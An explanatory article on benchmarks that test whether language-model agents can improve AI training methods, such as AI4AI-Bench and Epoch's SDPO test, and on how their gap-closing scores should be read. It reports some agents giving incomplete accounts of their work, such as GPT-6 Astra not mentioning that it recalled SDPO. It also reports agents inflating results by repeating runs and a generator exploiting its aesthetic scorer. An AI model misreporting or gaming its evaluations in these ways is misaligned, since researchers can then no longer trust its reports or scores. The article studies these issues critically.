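# Automated AI research by language-model agents: how far current systems close the gap to best-known methods

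## What does it mean for an agent to close the gap to the best-known method?

Automated AI research uses AI systems to do the work of AI researchers: thinking of a change to how a model learns, writing the code, running the experiment and deciding what to try next. Most systems that attempt it today are agents, which are language models that repeatedly write code, run it and read the results without a person directing each step. A harness, which is software such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The usual test is to give an agent a training method that already works and ask for a better one.

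In a well-known case from March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, set an agent to improve the training of a small language model whose code fits in 630 lines of Python. The agent had one file it could edit, one number to improve, and a time limit on each experiment. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

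We can't tell whether an 11% gain over the starting point is large, because a good human engineer might have found 12% or 60%. To know how far an agent got, we need a second point to measure towards.

### A session from start to finish

Benchmarks run Karpathy's loop under stricter rules. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a task based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent gets four hours, one Nvidia B300 graphics processor, and a repository (a folder of research code) that trains a language model of three billion parameters to solve Sokoban boards. According to the instructions, the model solves 60 of 512 test boards before training and 87 after training with the repository's own method.

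The agent begins by reading the code that launches training, generates boards, and assigns a reward for each solved or failed board. If it notices that the model settles early into a few repeated moves and stops exploring, it might reshape the reward or start the model on easier boards. It edits the code, launches a training run, and measures the result on a public set of boards. If the solve rate goes up, it keeps the edit as a fallback and looks for something better. If the model's moves collapse into one pattern, the agent's instructions are to stop that attempt and try another. The repository's own method trains for about 46 minutes, so four hours allow at most five full runs, and an agent that wants to test more than five ideas has to use shorter runs.

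When the time is up, the organisers discard any models the agent trained and copy only its edited code onto a clean machine. They then train the model from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the last three saved versions on 512 boards that the agent could not access. They use the best of the three scores as the final result.

Here the agent works on the training algorithm, the rules by which a model learns, including its objective, update rule and source of supervision. The Sokoban repository comes with GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt a problem several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. A hyperparameter is a number that the algorithm takes as given, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the algorithm or a hyperparameter because, as Chi and colleagues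 point out, one changed line can replace the learning rule and a thousand-line rewrite can leave the learning procedure unchanged.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a real change of algorithm, one that tuning the learning rate could not have produced. Methods like GRPO typically learn from a single number per attempt, which marks it right or wrong. The paper's method, SDPO, also uses the text returned after an attempt, such as an error message explaining why a program crashed, and turns it into a much denser learning signal.

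Both algorithms are used in post-training, which takes a model trained to predict the next word and trains it further to follow instructions or reason well. At this stage, a chatbot learns to answer a question instead of continuing its text.

The public boards in the Sokoban task are a proxy metric, an easily run measurement that the agent may use while working but that does not decide its score. In another of Chi and colleagues' tasks, the agent can check its progress on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but its score comes from the AIME, a harder American competition. An agent can therefore improve on the proxy metric without raising its score.

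Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. In Chi and colleagues' runs under Codex, the median output per session was about 11,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at the lowest setting and 109,000 at the highest.

Results also vary because of seed noise, the differences that appear when the same training code runs again with different random numbers. A Sokoban method that solves 87 boards in one run might solve 80 or 95 in the next, and the task's instructions include a warning to judge small improvements accordingly. The agent itself often adds more variation than the seed, since it may have a good idea in one session and a bad one in the next. *RSI-Prime* (2026) includes three independent runs of one agent, built on the model GLM-5.3, on each of several post-training tasks. The three runs scored 78.7, 79.3 and 79.9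 on a coding benchmark. On a writing benchmark they scored 25.8, 37.0 and 52.6, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of the agent's performance.

### Three layers of a training run

Researchers can get a better model out of a training run by working on systems engineering, data, or algorithm design. Systems engineering makes the same computation run faster, for example by rewriting a kernel, the low-level program that carries out one operation on the graphics processor. Data work changes what the model learns from, by choosing which texts to include, filtering some out, or having another model write new ones. Algorithm design changes how the model learns from that data.

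Chi and colleagues, who draw this division, think the algorithm layer matters most in the long run because the other two have limits. A kernel cannot run faster than the chip allows. Data is limited because human text is finite and synthetic text largely repeats what models already contain. A better algorithm, by contrast, yields more capability per unit of compute.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from people who built a benchmark for the algorithm layer, and it is easy to overstate. A faster kernel also benefits every later run on the same hardware, up to the ceiling, and nobody has shown that algorithms have no ceiling. The division is still useful to someone who rejects the ranking, because two agents can achieve the same gain through different abilities, one by finding better data and the other by finding a better objective.

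Some of the gain may come from changes to the harness around a model rather than from training. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets agents change both. In one run, the agent changed only the harness, and the model went from solving 6 of the 30 command-line tasks in a development set to solving 10.

### The share of the gap

The measure that makes results comparable is a simple fraction:

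share of the gap closed = (agent's score − baseline) / (reference point − baseline)

The baseline is the score the agent starts from and must beat. The reference point is the better score it is compared with. If the baseline is 40, the reference point is 60 and the agent reaches 45, it has gained 5 of the 20 points between them, or closed 25% of the gap.

If the reference point is instead 100, the highest score the test allows, the gap grows to 60 points. The agent's gain is still 5 points, so the share of the gap it closes falls to about 8%. The same experiment can therefore be reported as going 25% or 8% of the way, depending on the reference point.

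The baseline affects the result just as much, because a weaker starting method makes the same final score look like more progress. If the starting method had scored 20 and the agent still ended at 45 against a reference point of 60, it would have closed 62.5% of the gap. Chi and colleagues guard against this by running the repository's original code with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator as the agent's version, so that only the code differs.

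The fraction is negative when the agent does worse than the baseline and exceeds 100% when it beats the reference point. It also works when lower is better, as with training time, because both differences change sign. The fraction is unreliable when the gap is narrow. With a baseline of 40 and a reference point of 42, one point of seed noise is half the gap.

The share of the gap closed also depends on the unit of measurement. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect score is 1. In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, a submission reduced perplexity from the baseline's 53.4 to 16.2, which closes 71% of the gap to a perfect score. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss that models train on, so it makes more sense to take logarithms first. The loss falls from 3.98 to 2.79, with 0 as the optimum, which closes 30% of the gap.

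Averages also obscure large differences between tasks. Meng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5, the best of their six research agents, closed an average of 48% of the gap to a perfect score across five benchmarks, but 97% on AIME problems and 18% on the command-line tasks.

### What to measure against

Researchers use five kinds of reference point, and they license quite different conclusions.

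The task optimum is the best value a metric can take in principle, such as 100% correct. Its main advantage is that it leaves no room for dispute, because the metric fixes it before any agent runs. It shows how much improvement is possible in principle, but not whether any method could achieve it. One of Chi and colleagues' tasks starts from a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters that solves about 13% of its test problems after the repository's own training. Whether any training method could take a model that small to 100% is unknown, and scoring against the optimum does not separate the part of the gap that is impossible to close from the part that is only difficult.

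A published method fixes that problem, since somebody has reached the score. Benchmark builders take a recent paper, keep its datasets, baselines and scoring scripts, withhold the method, and test whether an agent can do as well. An agent that matches the paper has produced work of publishable quality, at least on that metric. But if the method appeared before the model's training data ends, or if the agent can search the internet, the agent could be recalling the method rather than devising one. The published score is also only where the researchers stopped, so much better scores may be possible.

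Human records come from open contests, often over speed. In one, contestants train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in as little time as possible. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a solution by Keller Jordan takes 2.59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the leading solution, from the company Hiverge, takes 1.98. An agent that started from Jordan's solution and got to 2.20 seconds would have closed 64% of the gap. The optimum here is zero seconds, which is useless as a yardstick, but the record has actually been achieved and anyone can check it. The post describes this record as "not super aggressively hillclimbed on", so beating it is less impressive than beating one that hundreds of people have tried to improve.

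*PostTrainBench* (2026) has agents post-train small base models that average 7.5% on its tests beforehand. According to Clark's newsletter *ImportAI 449*, the best agent at that time reached 23.2%, while the official models, which are the developers' own finished versions of the same base models, reached 51.1%. The agent had therefore closed 36% of the gap to the official models, or 17% of the gap to a perfect score. Comparing agents with official models shows how far they are from what a professional team ships, but it is weak evidence of who is the better researcher, because the team had more data, more compute and far more time.

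An agent can also be compared with human experts who work on the same task under the same budget. Only this comparison directly tests whether an agent could replace a researcher for the length of the test. Hiring experts is expensive, so their number is usually small. The length of the test also affects the result. A short deadline favors the agent because it types faster than any person, while a long one gives the expert time to understand the problem.

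### Hours, GPU-hours, tokens and dollars

"The same budget" can mean several things, including the same wall-clock time or the same number of GPU-hours. Wall-clock time is elapsed time. GPU-hours are elapsed time multiplied by the number of graphics processors, so ten hours on eight processors is 80 GPU-hours. An agent with a time limit but no limit on processors can run experiments in parallel, so in ten hours it might finish experiments that would take a week if run one after another.

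Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a budget of 100 million tokens per task, which counts everything the model reads, including stored text it has read before. This repeated text adds many tokens because a harness typically feeds the whole session history back to the model at each step. Chi and colleagues count only the tokens the model writes, because different harnesses replay different amounts of history. A token figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes.

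Dollar figures from different papers are not quite comparable, because they can cover almost entirely different costs. Meng and colleagues allow each run \$500 for training and running the model being improved, but this excludes the cost of running the agent's own language model. Chi and colleagues' dollar figures include that cost but leave out the processors.

In all these units, a budget is an upper limit, and agents often stop well before reaching it. Over five runs with \$2,500 available, GPT-6 Sol spent \$162.

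### Why forecasters watch the gap

Once someone finds a better training method, every later run can use it. Chi and colleagues mention Adam (a rule for updating a model's weights) and GRPO, each of which was invented in one research effort and has improved other people's training runs ever since. If agents could find methods like these, the next generation of models, including the next agents, would be better for the same compute. This possibility interests forecasters, some of whom build explicit models of how fast such a process could go. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers, who all expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on coming up with hypotheses or analysing results. An agent that has to choose what to try, and then make it work, is tested on the part of research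 they expected to take longer to automate. Better methods may also drive a large share of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, who considers gains in compute efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

The full loop, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, is called recursive self-improvement. Meng and colleagues, following an earlier survey, distinguish a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, each round starts from the changes that earlier rounds kept. In the stronger form, which the survey calls recursive progress, those changes also make later rounds better at finding improvements. Kahn notes that Karpathy's experiment was not quite recursive self-improvement, since the agent was tuning a different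 and much smaller model than the one it ran on. Meng and colleagues are similarly careful about their own results, which cover only gains within single runs. They did not test whether the improved systems do better research.

The inheritance argument also requires the gains to hold for much larger models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model, but Kahn describes that model as still fairly small, and the largest language models in Chi and colleagues' tasks have about seven billion parameters. A method that helps at that size may do nothing for a model a hundred times larger, and testing this takes far more than four hours on one processor.

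## How much of the distance to the task optimum do agents close in four hours?

The Sokoban session comes from one of the ten tasks in AI4AI-Bench, which Chi and colleagues released in August 2026. Averaged over the ten tasks, their best agent closed about 17% of the distance between the starting method and the task optimum. The average attempt closed about 7%, and more than two in five attempts made the method worse. Whether 17% is a lot depends on how far away the optimum really is and how good the starting methods were, and the benchmark is open to criticism on both points.

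### The ten tasks

Chi and colleagues froze a repository for each task, so every agent receives the same code, data and starting model. They admitted a repository only if it contained a training algorithm that its authors actually run, came with a fixed starting model, and had a final metric that anyone could recompute within half a day on one B300. The ten repositories cover ten families of algorithm.

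Five of the tasks train language models. One is Sokoban. Another trains a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters on about 8,000 examples of competition programming. A third uses distillation, in which a "student" model of the same size learns mathematics from a teacher model. The fourth trains a reward model, which learns to give the better of two answers a higher score. The fifth uses preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Its final metric is the share of 413 prompts on which the model follows every instruction exactly.

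The unlearning task is to remove what a one-billion-parameter model learned from a particular set of texts while preserving its other abilities. Two more tasks involve diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. One generates pictures, and a fixed scoring program rates how attractive they are. The other generates small molecules and is scored on how much probability it assigns to real molecules it was not trained on.

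The methods supplied with the last two repositories do no training. In the weight-averaging task, the agent must combine the weights of 72 versions of an image classifier into one better classifier. In the pruning task, it must set 70% of the weights in a 6.7-billion-parameter language model to zero while harming the model's predictions as little as possible. Chi and colleagues kept both tasks because choosing which weights to remove is also an algorithmic question.

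All ten tasks follow the Sokoban routine. The agent works for four hours on one B300, its submitted code gets a clean rerun of up to twelve hours, and an evaluator the agent never had access to computes the final score. The agent can't compute this score while it works, but it can check itself on 512 of the 2,985 test pairs in the reward-model task and use 2,000 of the 10,000 test images in the weight-averaging task. Chi and colleagues allow this because a full evaluation would take too much of the four hours. If the overlap has any effect, it should raise the agents' scores, yet they gained little on either task.

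Chi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna under Codex, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 under Claude Code. They ran every model except Kimi K3 at every reasoning effort its harness offers, which makes 29 configurations. Each configuration attempted each task once, for 290 attempts.

### From a raw result to a score

A perplexity and a solve rate have no common unit, so Chi and colleagues convert every result to a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale 0 is a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 is the repository's own method, and 1 is the task optimum. Two formulas meet at 0.1:

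at or below the baseline: score = 0.1 × (result − uninformative value) / (baseline − uninformative value)

above the baseline: score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The uninformative value is what a model would get by guessing, such as 0 for a solve rate or 50% for picking the better of two answers. The fraction in the second formula is the share of the gap closed, which equals (score − 0.1) / 0.9.

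Chi and colleagues chose a continuous scale, although a simple win or loss would have been easier to explain. They did so partly because they expect people to train agents on these tasks by reinforcement learning, and an agent learns very little when a near miss and a complete failure get the same score.

For perplexity, the scoring formula uses logarithms. The pruning submission that cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 closed 30% of the gap in logarithms, so its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Without the logarithm it would have scored 0.74, which would be misleading because early reductions in perplexity are easier to achieve. Halving perplexity from 50 to 25 reduces the model's loss by the same amount as halving it from 4 to 2, even though the first is a drop of 25 points and the second a drop of only 2.

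### The headline results

The mean score over all 290 attempts is 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250 over its five effort levels. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.191, Kimi K3 averaged 0.174, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest average, 0.117. Scores generally rose with reasoning effort, and submissions that changed how the model learns scored higher than those that changed only the run's settings.

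Opus 5 scored 0.250, which means it closed about 17% of the gap to the optimum. The scale gives 0.1 for returning the original code unchanged, so the agent gained 0.150 of the 0.9 available. The best single configuration, Opus 5 at medium effort, scored 0.288, or 21% of the gap by the same calculation. The overall mean of 0.166 corresponds to 7%.

In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent's version scored below the shipped method. In 19 of those, the code produced no usable model. Most of the rest fell just short, with about 80 of the 124 scoring between 0.09 and 0.1. With one attempt per configuration and task, seed noise could easily explain many of these narrow misses, and it could also explain some of the narrow wins.

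The scale is lenient towards failure, since an attempt that ruins the model loses at most 0.1 while a success can gain 0.9. Claude Sonnet 5, at its second-highest effort, produced a reward model that picked the better answer 38.3% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss and far below the shipped method's 74.9%. As a share of the gap this is roughly −146%, but it lowers the agent's score by only 0.1. This leniency is defensible because a research team whose new method turns out worse will keep the old one. Even giving every failed attempt the 0.1 that the old method would have earned raises the overall mean only from 0.166 to about 0.175.

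### From every Sokoban board to almost nothing on code

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The table gives the best final result on each task from any of the 29 configurations. Lower is better for the molecule and pruning metrics. The pruning share is calculated using logarithms.

| Task | Shipped method | Best of 29 | Optimum | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
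| Coding model, programs that pass all tests | 12.7% | 13.8% | 100% | 1% |
| Distillation, AIME problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 100% | 2% |
| Molecule generator, negative log-likelihood | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0 | 3% |
| Weight averaging, images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 100% | 5% |
| Reward model, better answer preferred | 74.9% | 77.1% | 100% | 9% |
| Unlearning, balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 12% |
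| Preference optimisation, prompts followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 100% | 34% |
| Pruning, perplexity | 53.4 | 13.0 | 1 | 36% |
| Picture generator, aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 23.23 | 68% |
| Sokoban, boards solved | 17.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Sokoban, most agents scored either very high or low. Five configurations produced a model that solved all the test boards, three more reached at least 88%, and one reached 55%. The remaining twenty scored 27% or below, including six that returned no model. Perfect scores were possible because a conventional program can work out the best move on any board. An agent that writes such a solver can generate as many expertly played games as it needs and train the model to copy them, whereas the shipped method has the model learn by trial and error. Most research problems don't come with a way to generate correct answers in bulk, so Sokoban is a poor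 guide to how agents would do on them.

The picture task is also lopsided. Seven configurations scored above 8, five of them Opus 5, and the other 22 stayed below 7. The 17.7 result is the second-largest advance in the table, but it needs some caution because the shipped method trains the generator to raise its score from an automatic aesthetic scorer, and the final metric is an aesthetic score too. A generator can therefore score very high by exploiting the scorer's quirks without making pictures that people would like better. Chi and colleagues also measure whether the pictures match their prompts and how much they differ from one another, which would help detect this, but neither measure counts toward the score.

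The 20-point gain on preference optimisation is harder to explain away, since it means the model followed its instructions exactly on about 82 more of the 413 prompts.

The coding model, by contrast, barely improved. The evaluator has the model write ten programs for each of 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. Only two of the 29 configurations did visibly better than the shipped method. One gained a tenth of a percentage point, and the other gained 1.1 points, or about 19 more correct programs out of 1,750. The molecule generator also changed little, with final values from 63.7 to 69.9 against a baseline of 65.8.

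The mean score across all 29 configurations is 0.34 on Sokoban and 0.33 on pruning. It is about 0.124 on the other eight tasks together, which corresponds to less than 3% of the gap. Sokoban and pruning account for around 70% of the margin by which the overall mean exceeds the shipped methods.

### Could any method reach the optimum?

A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters will almost certainly never solve every LiveCodeBench problem, however well someone trains it. If it could realistically solve at most 25% of them, the gap would be 12.3 percentage points instead of 87.3, and the best attempt would have closed 9% of it instead of 1%. If the limit were 20%, the same attempt would have closed 15%.

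Both limits are assumptions, and even using them raises the scores very little. A closer ceiling makes each gain count for more, but nearly all the attempts on this task made no gain. Opus 5 at medium effort, the best configuration overall, got 12.1% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the shipped method, so its average of 0.288 would be the same under any ceiling.

No model could reach the optimum on the molecule task. A negative log-likelihood of zero requires giving every molecule in the test set a probability of 1, but probabilities must add up to 1. If the test set held 10,000 different molecules, even a model that had memorised them all could not average below the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2. Moving the optimum from 0 to 9.2 only raises the share of the distance closed by the best attempt from 3.2% to 3.7%. The limit for a model that hasn't seen the test set must be higher than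 9.2, but how much higher is unclear.

The choice of optimum matters mainly for the pruning task. A perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every next word of ordinary text with certainty, which nobody expects of any language model, let alone one that has lost 70% of its weights. The natural target is the same model before pruning. If the unpruned model had a perplexity of 11, the best attempt, at 13.0, would have closed 89% of the gap instead of 36%, repairing most of the damage that the shipped method does. Using this target for the pruning task alone would add almost 0.05 to the best configuration's average.

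Something similar may be true of unlearning. Chi and colleagues normalise the unlearning score partly against a reference for the 90% of the data the model should keep. If a score of 1 means matching that reference, as the normalisation suggests, the shipped method already comes close at 0.887, and five attempts slightly exceeded the reference. The best of them closed only 12% of the gap between the shipped method and the theoretical optimum of 2.08.

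The distant optimum therefore makes the agents look worse than they were on pruning, and probably on unlearning. It does not explain the results on code, because the agents made almost no progress there.

### Dropping Sokoban and picking the best of 29

One task produced perfect scores for an unusual reason. Without it, the average score of Opus 5 at medium effort falls from 0.288 to 0.209, or from 21% of the gap to 12%. Opus 5's overall average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205.

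Excluding Sokoban also changes the ranking. The best configuration is then Opus 5 at maximum effort, with 0.231. It solved only 23% of the Sokoban boards, but it produced the 17.7 on the picture task. Which configuration ranks first therefore depends on one or two attempts that went unusually well, and small differences among the top configurations are weak evidence of which is better.

Taking the highest of the 29 scores on each task gives a more generous average of 0.343, or 27% of the gap. Opus 5 holds or shares the best result on eight of the ten tasks. Excluding Sokoban lowers the average to 0.270, or 19% of the gap.

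The 0.343 figure overestimates what an agent can do because it comes from choosing submissions by their final score. An agent sees only the proxy metric while it works, as would anyone choosing among the 29 submissions before the hidden evaluation. The highest of 29 noisy results also tends to benefit from luck. For example, the improvement from 12.7% to 13.8% on code may not recur in a second run.

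It is still informative as a rough upper bound for this set of attempts. A company could legitimately do research by running 29 agents on a problem, evaluating every submission on fresh data and keeping the best. According to Chi and colleagues, the language-model calls for all 290 sessions cost \$5,334, not counting the processors. The ten sessions with Opus 5 at medium effort cost \$166. Even if the company had chosen perfectly among all 29 agents, almost three quarters of the distance to the optimum would have remained.

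### How strong are the shipped methods?

A weak starting method makes any improvement look large, and on the two tasks with the highest average scores, the starting methods leave much of the permitted resources unused. The Sokoban recipe finishes training in about 46 minutes, although the rules allow twelve hours. The pruning recipe removes weights in a single pass and does no fine-tuning afterward. Fine-tuning the pruned model to recover lost performance is an obvious step that the rules permit, and one submission that did so brought perplexity to just over 13.

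Weak agents found much of the pruning gain too. GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort, which cost \$35 for all ten tasks, reduced perplexity to 20.4. If the repository had provided Terra's version as the starting point, the best result of 13.0 would have closed 15% of the remaining gap instead of 36%.

The short baseline probably matters less on Sokoban. Chi and colleagues told every agent to write a recipe that makes good use of the twelve hours, but 14 of the 23 configurations that returned a model solved fewer than 30% of the boards. The perfect scores came from a different way of learning, but some of the modest improvements, from 17% to 23% or 27%, could well be what the original recipe would have achieved with more time. The reference result of 87 boards comes from a 46-minute run of that recipe, and running it for the full twelve hours would show whether more time explains those improvements.

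Chi and colleagues defend their baseline as "the strictest one available". They argue that researchers might have tuned a published method on a different evaluation, and that an agent could beat an official model just by assembling more data than the model's developer had. When both versions of the code run under identical conditions, a better result has to come from the agent's changes.

That is a good defence of using the comparison to attribute gains, but it doesn't show that the shipped code is hard to beat. Two methods can have the same twelve hours available and use very different amounts of them. Chi and colleagues' conclusion is consistent with some of the starting points being easy to beat. They write that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one", which an agent can only do if the repository didn't already have a competent default.

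The criticism doesn't apply equally to every task. On code, distillation and molecules, 29 configurations of capable agents found almost no improvement. The shipped methods for these tasks may be close to the best possible with those models and data, or the agents may have missed large improvements. The scores don't show which is true. To find out, someone would have to demonstrate a better method.

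### Newer models and the missing human

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results from a similar test that included stronger models released since Chi and colleagues ran their study. Each of the test's 45 tasks, from the AI company Scale AI, has a working baseline and a theoretical best score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap between the two on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 closed roughly a quarter.

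The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 29.7% and Opus 5's 17% does not measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. Yi and Gosai's newer benchmark also allows an agent up to twelve hours on an H100, an older Nvidia processor, and counts losses in full down to −100%, whereas Chi and colleagues' scale shrinks them. Comparisons within the newer benchmark are safer. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% there, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored nearly five points higher.

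The problem of unreachable optima applies here too. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best "isn't always achievable", and give zero loss as an example. On tasks about pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents may be bad at improving pre-training, but if those tasks use loss as their metric, part of the shortfall exists because no model can predict text perfectly.

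Neither set of scores shows how the agents compare with people. Chi and colleagues say that their baseline is not a claim about human performance, and no human expert attempted the ten tasks under the same conditions. A good researcher with four hours and one B300 might have closed 5% of the gap, or 40%. The short deadline favors the agent, but a specialist would have known from the start that the model needed fine-tuning after pruning. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, updated in October 2026, instead scores agents against results already achieved in published work, by humans and by frontier models.

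## Can agents match a published method they have not seen?

The research organisation Epoch AI tested this with a single paper. It gave agents a strong existing baseline, withheld the paper, and measured how much of the paper's gain the agents could produce with a method of their own. The best agent produced 15% of it (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

In Epoch's test, InnovationEval, the withheld paper is *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The paper came out in January 2026, too late to be in the training data of the two models Epoch set out to test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

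### How SDPO works

SDPO fixes a weakness in GRPO, which gives each attempt in a group a reward, often 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. From these rewards GRPO computes an "advantage", the number that determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages each token:

GRPO: advantage of every token = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Every token in a passing program gets an advantage of +0.75, and every token in a failing program gets −0.25, even if only one line of the failing program was wrong. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

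SDPO gets more out of a failed attempt by adding the error message, or whatever other feedback came back, to the prompt and having the same model re-read its original attempt. The model writes nothing new at this stage. It only computes how probable each token of the attempt looks now that the feedback is in front of it. In this role the model is a "self-teacher", and the advantage comes from comparing its probabilities with the original ones:

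SDPO: advantage of a token = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In one example from the paper, the prompt requests a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a program that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The program's range ends at "n + 1", so removing the "+ 1" would fix it. Suppose the model gave that token a probability of 90% and the self-teacher gives it 5%. The advantage is then log(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, so the update strongly lowers the token's probability. Tokens to which the model and the self-teacher give similar probabilities get an advantage near zero, so the update changes them little.

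The algorithm makes the same comparison for tokens the model could have written instead, so the update can make some tokens more likely as well as making others less likely. It holds the self-teacher fixed during the update, because otherwise the self-teacher could come to agree with the model by learning to ignore the feedback.

Ordinary distillation from a stronger model also gives detailed guidance on every token, but a developer training its best model has no stronger one to distill from. SDPO instead uses the same model as the teacher and gives it more information.

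On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also works when the environment returns only a right-or-wrong mark, because it can give the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same question. In that setting, it averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. After five hours of training, however, it was behind GRPO in three of the ten combinations of model and task.

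An engineer can add SDPO to a GRPO pipeline mainly by replacing the advantages, so an agent that thought of the idea would not have needed to build a large new system to try it.

### From 35% to 15%

Epoch gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. A training run in the SDPO paper's science experiments took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, so the budget was enough for about 125 runs of that size. The agents had to do the whole project themselves, from choosing an idea to analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

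Of the two, only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Owen and Bye think 15% is fairer. They compare scores after similar amounts of elapsed time, because Sol's method made training much slower. They also exclude gains from Sol's repetition of nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score without improving the method.

Some made-up numbers show how the adjustments work. Suppose the baseline scores 40 and SDPO scores 48, a gap of 8 points. Sol's method finishes at 42.8, which closes 35% of the gap, but it takes twice as long as SDPO. In the time SDPO takes, Sol's method reaches only 41.8, a gain of 1.8 points. If 0.6 of those points come from repeating runs and keeping the luckiest, the method itself contributes 1.2 points, or 15% of the gap.

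The time adjustment is reasonable because the baseline might also have improved with more training time. The SDPO paper also compares methods at equal training times, which puts SDPO at little disadvantage because re-reading an attempt is much faster than writing one. A slow method that ends up with a better model may still be worth having, but it has to improve the model more than any other use of the extra hours would.

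Even the 15% probably overstates how much was discovered. According to Owen and Bye, Sol seems to have got its improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

### Does it help to know the answer?

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. This made them unsuitable for the original test, but they could still be used to test whether a model that remembers the method can make it work.

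GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye attribute most of the model's score to memory. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, which added little to its score.

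Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Fable 5 still scored below the published result, as had the models that recalled the paper.

Coming up with the idea was apparently not the only obstacle, since none of these attempts matched the paper. Fable 5 is the most informative case because Epoch tested the same model with and without the text. Astra's advantage over Sol is harder to interpret because Astra is a stronger model and had probably also seen the answer.

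An agent can wrongly reject a good published idea because it implemented the idea poorly or tested it on unfavorable tasks. The SDPO paper includes two changes that made training much more stable. One keeps the self-teacher from changing too quickly, for example by averaging the model's recent weights, and the other uses a more symmetric measure of the difference between student and teacher. An agent that leaves these out may see training go badly and blame the idea. It may also happen to pick tasks where SDPO does worse than GRPO, as it did on some tasks in the paper's own experiments. Either could have happened to Fable 5.1, but this is a guess.

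The agents seem to be weak both at having ideas and at carrying them out. Without the paper, neither Sol nor Fable 5 came up with anything comparable to SDPO. A test that gives one combined score can't measure how much each weakness contributes to the shortfall.

### Why the best of ten runs looks better than it is

Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress, which can raise the reported score without improving the method.

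Suppose a method's true average score is 41.2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across random seeds. A single run will usually score between 40.2% and 42.2%. If an agent does ten runs and reports only the highest score, we should expect that score to be about 42.7%, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

If ten runs are independent and their results are normally distributed, the best result has an even chance of overestimating the mean by more than 1.5 standard deviations. The best result falls below a given value only if all ten do, which has probability p¹⁰ if each run has probability p of falling below it. This equals 50% when p is 0.933, and 93.3% of values in a normal distribution lie below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected value of the best result is almost the same, at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

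In this example, the agent would on average report about 42.7% for a method whose true average is 41.2%. SDPO's gain on LiveCodeBench was 7.6 points, so an agent that changed nothing would appear to have closed 20% of the gap, more than the 15% Sol achieved after adjustment. The one-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the inflation is proportional to it.

More runs help the agent, but slowly. The best of two runs is expected to beat the mean by 0.56 standard deviations, and the best of a hundred by 2.5. The gap is smaller if the runs are not independent, for example if they continue from the same partly trained model.

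Scoring the chosen model on fresh questions corrects for lucky guesses on the original set, but not for luck in training. One run may have produced a model that really is better than the other nine, and that model will keep its lead on new questions, but the next person to use the method can't expect the same luck. Training again with new random numbers corrects for this too, and Chi and colleagues do so when they discard an agent's models and rerun its code.

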